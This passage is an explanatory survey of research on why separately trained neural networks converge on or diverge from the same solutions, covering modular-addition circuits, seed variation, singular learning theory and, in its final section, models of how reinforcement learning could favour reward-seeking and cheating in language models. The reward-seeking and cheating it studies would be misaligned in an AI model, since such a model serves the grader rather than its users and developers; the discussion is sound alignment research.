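Every group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any selection that distinguishes the group's elements. All the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied used the algorithm, but the selection varied with the random seed. In 50 runs on the shuffles of five objects, networks most often used two representations and sometimes more. The most common were a particular four-dimensional representation and a one-dimensional one that records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. A six-dimensional one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the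 networks use circuits from the same family but not always the same ones. Strong universality would mean that every run develops the same circuits.

Networks were expected to prefer simpler representations, but a representation's dimension only roughly predicted how often it appeared. Of two four-dimensional representations, the one that appeared clearly less often performed better for the same total size of weights. A theory of training could try to explain these frequencies even if it could not predict which representations any one run would learn.

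Other researchers have interpreted such networks differently. In 2024, Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized classes that a group divides into, such as the odd and even numbers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) described another structure, the ρ-set circuit. So whether two networks count as having the same algorithm depends partly on which account researchers use to compare them.

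### A single abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that all these circuits are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

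This method requires a modulus with suitable factors, which a prime does not have. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets. When the modulus is 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all multiples of 6, such as 0, 6 and 12, so it groups them into an exact coset. When the modulus is 67, a prime, the same neuron responds to 0, 6 and 12 with strengths of 1, 0.996 and 0.982, so it still groups them, but less strictly. A network with several frequencies has several such groupings, and the right answer is the number that fits all of them best.

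The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If a network adds up equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large. In experiments with prime and composite moduli, the number of frequencies that networks used grew logarithmically.

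McCracken and colleagues also fitted simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with these waves often left accuracy intact, although the later layers of transformers required a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, networks learned frequencies that gave exact cosets more often than other frequencies.

The theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker evidence than these experiments. Any neuron whose response is a wave satisfies the definition, because the numbers it responds to positively are always neighbours once the dial is relabelled to suit its frequency. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple because they "came up with a very powerful definition". To that extent, universality under the abstract description is true by definition. At the extreme, describing every successful network as adding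 two numbers would guarantee universality.

The other claims by McCracken and colleagues could have turned out false. Neurons might not have responded in waves, and the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus. It does grow this way in networks with a single hidden layer and a fixed, separate input for each number, which use every available frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

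Accuracy alone does not seem to be a reason to use few frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks of 128 neurons to add modulo 23. The loss was about 0.03 with the neurons spread over 4 frequencies, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with them spread over all 11.

The abstract algorithm is therefore informative about how many frequencies most networks use, but it omits details that can matter. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed on pairs at particular distances from each other. Predicting these errors requires knowing that the network used the Pizza algorithm.

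### Which frequencies a network uses

For a modulus of 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same waves. A network with a trainable embedding typically uses about five of them. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and nothing in the task favors one frequency over another.

This follows from a symmetry. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 = 17, and doubling each number gives another correct sum, 7 + 27 = 34. Doubling therefore renames the symbols but leaves the addition table unchanged, and it turns a network that uses frequency k into one that uses 2k. The random initial weights have the same distribution for every symbol, so the renamed run is exactly as likely as the original, averaged over random seeds and choices of training examples. The same holds for multiplication by any number from 1 to 112, and since 113 is prime, some multiplier turns any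 given frequency into any other. If every network uses five frequencies, each of the 56 possible frequencies must appear in 5/56 of runs, or about 9%.

The symmetry sorts the sets of five frequencies into 68,211 families of 56 sets each. Only sets in the same family must be equally likely, so a theory could predict that some families are more common than others. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza circle usually comes with a second circle at twice its frequency, which works well on the input pairs that the first one confuses. But in a theory that averages over seeds and training examples, the symmetry makes every individual frequency equally likely.

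The initial weights of a particular run do break the symmetry. He and colleagues showed how in networks with one hidden layer, small initial weights and training on the complete addition table. At first, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of waves of all frequencies. Let u be the size of one such wave in the neuron's input weights and v its size in the output weights. While the weights are small, the waves do not affect each other, and each follows approximately

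du/dt = 2puv cos D, dv/dt = pu² cos D,

where D measures how far the input and output waves are out of step. Training reduces D, and each layer's wave speeds up the growth of the other, as in the two-weight network. Small initial differences therefore become large. Take two waves that are both in step and have the same ratio of u to v, equal to √2. If one starts 10% larger, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold.

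The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron thus normally starts out large and nearly in step. He and colleagues proved that when the waves start at equal size, the one closest to being in step comes to dominate with high probability. Someone who has the initial weights can therefore predict a neuron's frequency. The equations also explain the outcome, because they show how different initial weights would have changed it.

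This does not yet predict which five frequencies a whole network will use. The proof assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and that the network has no trainable embedding. Wide networks without a trainable embedding use every frequency. With a modulus of 23, He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies among 512 neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a similar network, nearly equal numbers of neurons settled on each frequency, as the symmetry would suggest. Networks use only a few frequencies when their neurons share a trainable embedding, and the waves in different neurons may then no longer grow independently.

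The theory also starts by splitting the weights into waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes waves are the right components, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data instead.

Training also does not force every neuron to settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a network with a single ReLU neuron. If the neuron initially responds to only one pair of inputs and its output favours wrong answers for that pair, gradient descent reduces the response until the neuron outputs zero for every input. Its gradient is then zero, so its weights stop changing. In Memana's example, the weights end up spread equally over all frequencies, which would be 1/56 each for a modulus of 113. Random initial weights near this example have a small but positive probability of the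 same outcome. A single neuron cannot solve the task, so this does not contradict the results for wide networks, but it rules out a general law that every neuron settles on one frequency.

### Shared fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state from one step to the next. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared such networks on three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. For each task, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 random seeds for every combination of four architectures, two nonlinear operations, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

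In the simplest task, a network receives input on three channels, each of which occasionally carries a +1 or a −1, and must output the latest such value for every channel. A representative network stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, which are internal states that stay the same without new input and to which the network returns after a small disturbance. These points lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Between them were unstable fixed points, from which the state moves towards one corner or another.

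Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared networks by turning each one into a diagram of its fixed points and the probabilities of moving between them. These diagrams were very similar across architectures, but the geometry of the internal states, measured with similarity scores such as CKA, differed systematically with the architecture and the nonlinear operation. On another task, some trained networks were closer in geometry to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different nonlinear operation.

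Maheswaranathan and colleagues compare this to universality in physics and hope that theorists can work out the shared properties from the simplest network in each class, as physicists do with the Ising model. But their study involved no coarse-graining, and the task accounts for part of the agreement, because any network that has to hold eight different memories indefinitely needs at least eight persistent states. The arrangement of the unstable points is more informative, because the task does not determine it as directly.

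The agreement had exceptions. The comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the total. In a task of adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another, the layout of fixed points varied with the nonlinear operation. All the architectures used essentially the same strategy for that task, but the simplest one kept the running total along a single direction of its internal state, while the others spread it over many.

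## Why runs with equal loss end in different solutions

Most of the networks in the previous section gave the same answers and differed only in how they computed them. Runs of the same class can also learn different functions that disagree only on inputs unlike the training data, as networks A and C do in the first section.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained copy of the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier that outputs the label. On MNLI examples held back from training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same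 label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails on a second test, HANS, which includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs on three kinds of pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

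| Kind of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

These runs all fail on passives, but their accuracy on swapped sentences varies from run to run. The MNLI scores did not predict either result.

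McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many minima that are about equally attractive, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the runs that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words to lie in separate basins.

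### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which learning the wrong rule improves performance on the training data. In one example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. The ink did predict cancer in those photographs, so using it would improve predictions in every run. In an underspecified procedure, the wrong rule fits the data no better than the right one, and the defects vary from run to run.

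D'Amour and colleagues looked for such variation by training the image classifier ResNet-50 with 50 random seeds and fine-tuning a larger classifier, BiT, 30 times from one pretrained copy. They tested all of these models on ordinary and distorted photographs. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
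| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones. Similarly, ten fine-tuned copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. This was true even after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of images.

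Two classifiers can be equally accurate but make errors on different inputs. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the scores that determine the classifiers' decisions. Its measure is roughly the share of test examples one must set aside before a run's scores look like those of a typical run.

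Small differences in test accuracy, however, can exaggerate how much runs differ. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.21 points on unlimited data from the same source. Each run gets slightly different examples wrong, and chance determines how many of them are in the test set. For a larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation would remain on unlimited data. The 66-point range on swapped sentences is far too wide to come from chance in the choice of test examples.

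### Pretraining from many seeds

Fine-tuning runs share almost all their initial weights. To build the *PolyPythias* collection, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) instead repeated all of pretraining, using ten seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million weights.

The random seed made little difference by most measures. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and the models went through the same phases of learning. Simple classifiers could predict grammatical features from the activations about equally well in every run. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were runs of the largest model size, and both had loss spikes during training.

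The individual answers agreed less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training it was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as when two models choose evenly among four options, this means that they give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. These models are small and get many questions wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement, so the figure may be higher for current models.

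### Averages that hide two groups

Some abilities appear abruptly as language models grow. One view is that a model needs a certain size to acquire them, and another is that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual improvement look like a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose a third explanation, in which each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and the probability of learning it rises gradually with model size.

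Suppose that runs that learn a task score 90% and all others score 0%.

| Model size | Runs that learn the task | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but no run scores close to 36%. A researcher who trains one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump, and another researcher with different seeds might see it at a different size.

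Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Successful runs appeared suddenly at this threshold, and networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers. Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a measure based on the loss.

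Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times would cost too much, so the researchers gave the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 new random weights. They then continued its training on mixtures of news and exam questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the data were exam questions, most runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test. At 10%, one group of runs still failed to answer in the required format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored about 25%. The model with 1.5 billion weights reached that score with 10% exam questions. The ability that separated the two groups is modest, mostly a matter of format, but the groups could not be told apart by their training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds.

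Another experiment resembles the choice between networks A and C. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. The first rule, which is correct, moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the second moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" But for "The dog that can swim has eaten", the first rule gives "Has the dog that can swim eaten?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" Other sentences in the training data indirectly favoured one rule or the other through their structure. When 90% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks applied it every time, but some applied the wrong rule every time. Networks of both kinds appeared even when all of these sentences favoured the correct rule.

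### Predicting a probability

When runs split in this way, the best forecast for a new run is a probability, unless the forecaster can use the run's initial weights and data order. A forecast of 70% can be tested on 80 new runs, where the observed share should usually fall between about 60% and 80%. A forecast can also be explanatory if it identifies what would raise or lower the probability. In modular addition, a symmetry makes every frequency equally likely. No symmetry relates the two rules for forming questions, so changes to the data or the network can shift the odds between them.

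Detecting rare outcomes requires many runs. If one run in ten learns the wrong rule, an experiment with ten seeds has a 35% chance of including no such run. Developers usually train their largest models only once, so researchers would have to estimate the probability for those models from smaller ones or from a theory.

### The free energy of a region

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory addresses the choice between solutions most directly. It describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates it according to how well that setting accounts for the data. This produces the posterior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory to compare two regions of weight space, each surrounding a different solution.

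After n samples, the posterior probability of a region U is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over the region, φ is the prior and L(w) is the average loss per sample. The region's free energy is F = −ln Z. A lower free energy means a higher probability, and the difference between two free energies is the logarithm of the odds.

We can estimate Z in two steps. Let L now stand for the lowest loss in the region. A setting of the weights whose loss is higher by ε counts for less by a factor of e^(−nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss contribute much. Suppose that the volume of settings within ε of the lowest loss shrinks as ε^λ. Then Z is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ), and

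F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum span a distance proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = ½. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ = ¼. A loss that is quadratic in all d directions has λ = d/2, but for networks λ is usually less than half the number of weights, because some changes to the weights don't affect the loss. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the solutions form the curve ab = 1. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a strip around this curve with width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is ½ instead of 1.

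Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat λ as a measure of complexity. A solution that works for a wide range of weights has a low λ and counts as simple, while one that requires many weights to take precise values has a high λ.

### When the more accurate solution takes over

Let U surround a simple solution and V a more accurate but more complex one. If U's loss is higher by ΔL and V's learning coefficient is higher by Δλ, then

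F(U) − F(V) ≈ nΔL − Δλ ln n.

The posterior favours the simple solution as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / ΔL.

If the two solutions differ by 0.001 in loss and by 5 in learning coefficient, the right side is 5,000, and the solutions are equally probable at about 54,500 samples.

| Samples n | Cost of U's extra loss, nΔL | Cost of V's extra complexity, Δλ ln n | Log-odds in favour of U |
|---|---|---|---|
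| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | 36.1 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | −42.4 |

At 10,000 samples, the odds in favour of the simple solution are more than a thousand trillion to one. With enough data, the accurate solution becomes more likely, because the penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number.

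When two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the simpler one by odds of about n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the solutions' learning coefficients. More data of the same kind increases these odds. Network C, which returns the second of two numbers instead of the larger, needs only one of its three neurons, so it probably has the lowest learning coefficient of the four networks in the first section. If so, collecting more examples in which the second number is larger would make Bayesian learning more likely to ignore the first number.

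The switch is also abrupt. In the worked example, both solutions have a probability of at least 20% only for sample sizes between about 53,000 and 56,000. If training runs were random draws from this posterior, almost all of them would agree outside that range. But in the experiment with questions, both rules appeared across runs when 10%, 90% and 100% of the relevant sentences favoured the correct one. Unless the two rules were nearly tied in all three cases, either gradient descent does not sample from the posterior or the formula omits something important.

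### Whether the result describes gradient descent

For the two-weight network, the posterior can correctly predict proportions across many runs without describing any single run. If the prior is symmetric between positive and negative weights, the posterior gives equal probability to the two branches of the curve ab = 1. The initial weights determine which branch a run reaches. If they are random, half the runs end on each branch, as the posterior predicts. This agreement comes from the symmetry between the branches and is not guaranteed for solutions that are not mirror images.

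In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus acknowledged that the group uses Bayesian learning as an idealised model of gradient descent because gradient descent is so hard to analyse. The group then checks the predictions on real networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one such check, made by Carroll and colleagues in 2025, in which transformers had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input and apply it to a new case. Training first approached a solution that worked for new rules, and later moved to one that had memorised the rules in the training data. The first solution had the lower estimated learning coefficient, so the order matches the theory if more training steps have a similar effect to more samples, which the theory does not derive.

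In the comments on Chan's post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why large networks generalize. A commenter who works on the theory said it had not. They said it shows that very large models need not generalize poorly under Bayesian learning, but does not explain why networks trained by gradient descent do well. They still expected the posterior probabilities of regions to govern the statistics of training runs "to a significant degree". Another commenter objected that the theory shows only that some solutions are strongly favoured, not that they are good.

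Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about the formula, whose two terms dominate when n is large enough. A sceptic argued that very large networks are the opposite case, with few samples per weight, and guessed that they already generalize before the two terms dominate.

The estimate of Z above shows how this could happen. If the volume of good settings is Cε^λ, the free energy has an extra term, −ln C, that does not depend on n. If one solution allows each of a million weights a range 0.1% wider than the other, the free energies differ by about 1,000, compared with 54.5 for the complexity term at the switch in the worked example. The gap in λ may also grow with the size of the network, but ln n grows so slowly that more data would do little to make the complexity term dominate.

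The theory's defender replied that physicists and statisticians routinely use such approximations at finite n, and that only experiments can show where they fail. The sceptic thought that theorists could also estimate the omitted terms directly, but conceded that the argument so far was not conclusive. The sceptic also doubted that all the weights that implement a given function lie in one small region, and that current methods for estimating the learning coefficient measure it. If those methods do not, experiments such as Carroll and colleagues' would be harder to interpret.

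### Four runs with a similar development

Researchers at Timaeus have also used the theory's tools to compare whole training runs. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained from four seeds. For each head and each token in a sample of text, they calculated a susceptibility, which measures whether small random changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to worsen the model's prediction of that token.

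Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. At several stages of training, Wang and colleagues used a standard method, UMAP, to plot the tokens as points, with tokens that had similar susceptibilities close together. In all four runs, the points formed a long, thin body, and word endings, numbers and other types of token came to occupy similar places in it across runs. The researchers call this arrangement a body plan.

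One part of its development corresponds to a known mechanism, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" has occurred before and "the" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". A head in the first layer records which token came before each token, and an induction head in the second layer uses this to find what followed last time. As the circuit formed, the body thickened because repeated text moved away from the rest. But different heads did the work in each run:

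| Run | Previous-token heads, first layer | Induction heads, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The numbering of the heads is arbitrary, like the order of neurons in a layer, but the runs also differed in how many heads shared a job, which is not arbitrary. In every run, spaces that follow other spaces came to form a fin on the body, which suggests that the model learns to count them. In the first two runs, the fin began as a separate cluster that broke away from the body, but in the other two it did not.

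Wang and colleagues examined only the first run closely and do not know what caused these differences. They caution that the method may not reveal structure in larger models, that UMAP distorts distances and that the fin probably depends on how their model divides text into tokens. Four runs are also too few to show what is universal.

### Data as the lever over solutions

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers control which solution they get mainly through the data. The usual methods of making a model behave as intended, such as fine-tuning on good examples or human preferences, change its training data or feedback but not its architecture. In the talk, Hoogland emphasized data because the same architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

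The free energy formula suggests how data could change the outcome. Suppose a shortcut fails on one training example in 2,000 and each failure adds 2 to the loss, which gives the loss gap of 0.001 used in the worked example. Doubling the share of such examples doubles the gap and moves the switch from 54,500 samples to about 25,400. At the new switch point, the data include about 25 examples on which the shortcut fails, compared with 27 before. In this simple model, the number of examples that distinguish the two rules matters much more than the total amount of data. The calculation assumes that the new examples leave both learning coefficients unchanged, but changing real data might alter them.

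Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are especially concerned about the period before the switch. Even if perfect behaviour would give the lowest possible loss, training may settle on a simpler approximation that is slightly less accurate on the training data and much worse elsewhere. They also admit that it may be impossible to understand how data shapes behaviour well enough to rule this out.

The seed experiments support part of this argument, because changing the data mixture changed how many runs learned the answer format or the correct grammatical rule. But runs with the same mixture could still reach different solutions, so the data changed how likely each solution was without always determining which one a run would reach.

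### Why patchwork solutions may come first

The philosopher David Freeborn thinks that networks often settle for a patchwork of separate rules, each adequate for some inputs, when one general rule would cover them all. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives three reasons:

- **Availability.** Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and many of these are patchworks.
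- **Discoverability.** Gradient descent makes small local improvements, so it tends to find separate fixes before it finds a rule that connects them.
- **Stability.** Once a patchwork fits the training data, the loss provides little reason to replace it.

A network therefore usually learns a general rule only if something also keeps pushing it towards simplicity and the task has a simple regularity that the network can represent.

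Freeborn's main example is modular addition. The transformers that learned it first memorised the training examples and failed on all others. Long after fitting the training data, they switched to the general algorithm, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Weight decay pushed them towards simpler solutions, and Freeborn says that without it they would have gone on memorising. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that language models for which arithmetic is only a small part of the training text rely on many separate heuristics, such as neurons that respond when a number lies in a certain range.

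Grokking also shows a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. The training set stays the same throughout, so the posterior does not change, yet the network moves from memorising the training data to a general solution. The delay must come from the path that training takes, which is the subject of Freeborn's second and third reasons. This order is not a general law, since transformers in Carroll and colleagues' experiment found the general solution first and memorised later.

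Freeborn also argues that making networks larger will not by itself overcome fragmentation. The experiment with questions is some evidence against this. Three-layer networks typically scored about 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules, so they were not applying either one consistently. Most six-layer networks applied a single rule consistently, but a few of these applied the wrong one, so even a network that has overcome fragmentation may not have learned the rule its developers intended.

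## Predicting which traits reinforcement learning favours

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a grader, often an automated program, gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely. As with the two rules for forming questions, different solutions can do equally well. One model might write working code because users want it, and another because it expects the grader to reward working code. Researchers call the second model a reward-seeker. The two models behave alike unless the grader rewards something users don't want or there is no grader.

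A model can also earn high rewards without representing reward. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead. Whether training produces a reward-seeker is therefore an open question, and several researchers have tried to answer it with models of selection.

### The simplest selection model

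Call any property of an attempt a trait, such as reasoning about what the grader wants. Let p be the share of attempts that show the trait, and let Δ be the extra reward that these attempts earn on average. If the share grows in proportion to its size and to its advantage over the average attempt, then

dp/dt = Δ p(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing variants in a population. Under it, the log-odds of the trait, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at the constant rate Δ. Log-odds are −6.9 at 0.1% and 0 at 50%, so a trait that starts in 0.1% of attempts reaches half of them at time 6.9/Δ. Starting from 1% shortens this only to 4.6/Δ.

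*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the same two factors in words. A pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and its final share also depends on how likely it was at the start. The post compares this to Bayesian updating. In the replicator equation the match is exact, because the final log-odds equal the initial log-odds plus the accumulated advantage.

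The equation for an actual training algorithm is slightly different, and the difference matters. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, analysed a model that chooses among a few actions. Its probabilities come from a softmax over adjustable scores, one for each action. Gradient descent raises an action's score in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, since the algorithm can only learn from actions that the model tries. With two actions, the log-odds then rise at the rate

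2Δ p(1 − p),

which is tiny while the trait is rare. Getting from 0.1% to half now takes 506/Δ instead of 6.9/Δ, and getting there from 1% takes 54/Δ. A trait that starts out ten times rarer needs about nine times as long, compared with one and a half times as long in the simplest model.

### How the starting checkpoint shapes the result

The extra factor in Geodesic's model also shifts the ratio between two equally rewarded traits towards the more common one, because it gets the larger update at every step. Under the replicator equation, that ratio never changes. Suppose that 6% of attempts succeed in one way, 4% succeed in another and the rest fail. In Geodesic's model, the split between the two ways goes from 60:40 to about 82:18 by the time 90% of attempts succeed, and to about 92:8 at 99%.

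Geodesic applied this to motives. In its example, a model has three patterns of thought, one that usually fails the task and two that do it equally well. The two successful patterns behave differently only outside training, where one fails to do what the developers intended. Runs that started with different mixtures of these two had identical success rates throughout training, so nobody could have distinguished them by reward alone. But they ended up dominated by different patterns and behaved differently on new tasks.

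Unequal rewards complicate this. Suppose cheating always earns a reward of 1, while the honest strategy earns 0.8 on average because the model can complete only 80% of tasks honestly. Failures earn nothing. At first, when almost every attempt fails, honest attempts increase relative to cheating if they are more than 1.25 times as common. Once the average reward reaches 0.7, they have to be more than three times as common. When the average exceeds 0.8, honest attempts earn less than the average and begin to decline. Starting with many more honest attempts can therefore delay cheating for a long time, but in this model the strategy with the highest reward always dominates eventually.

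Real training estimates the average from a small batch of attempts, so chance also affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended with different strategies, and some starting points that looked safe in the smooth equations occasionally led to cheating. As with the random seeds in the previous section, the best forecast for such a run gives the probability of each outcome.

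Geodesic presents this as a source of intuitions and leaves open whether it holds for language models. The amplification depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities, and the analysis covers only one task at a time. Geodesic does cite one experiment, by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which language models fine-tuned to mix several patterns of thought changed in a similar way during reinforcement learning.

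### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Companies train their models on many kinds of task at once. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, asks how the number of training environments affects the outcome. It sorts attempts into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't, and makes these assumptions:

- Each approach has its own level of skill, which improves faster the more often the model uses that approach. Either one could eventually reach a perfect score.
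- The model shifts towards whichever approach currently earns more.
- Progress in one environment partly transfers to others. This applies to both skills and to the habit of reasoning about reward.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete ordinary skills either by starting with an advantage that they improve too slowly to remove, or by starting level with them and improving faster. Adding environments strengthens traits that transfer between them. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills, enough variety will make it dominant even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes. On a plot of initial rarity against number of environments, with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is nearly straight.

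A simplified version shows where a straight line could come from. It assumes that the advantage of reward-seeking fades as ordinary skill catches up, so one environment supplies a fixed total advantage over all of training, say 5. It also assumes that each further environment adds 0.5 through transfer. The table shows how many environments reward-seeking needs to reach half of all attempts.

| Starting share | Total advantage needed, replicator equation | Environments | Total advantage needed, gradient equation | Environments |
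|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 1 | 54 | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 5 | 506 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 10 | 5,009 | about 10,000 |

With the gradient equation, a trait ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. The line is curved with the replicator equation, and the variety of environments matters much less.

*Physics of RL* also reports simulations in which environments differed in difficulty and in how similar they were. The boundaries had similar slopes for three quite different arrangements of environments, and the post suggests a connection to universality. The hope is that most details of training don't affect the outcome and a handful of quantities control it, as renormalization shows for magnets. But the post contains no coarse-graining calculation, and the similar slopes may have a simpler explanation. In the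 simplified version, the slope comes from the rule for updating the weights, and the arrangement of environments only shifts the boundary.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking starts with an advantage. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned in training. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that skill gained without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about it. A commenter proposed adding a penalty for each skill. With that penalty, training might never develop both reward-seeking and ordinary skill if the first only works on top of the second.

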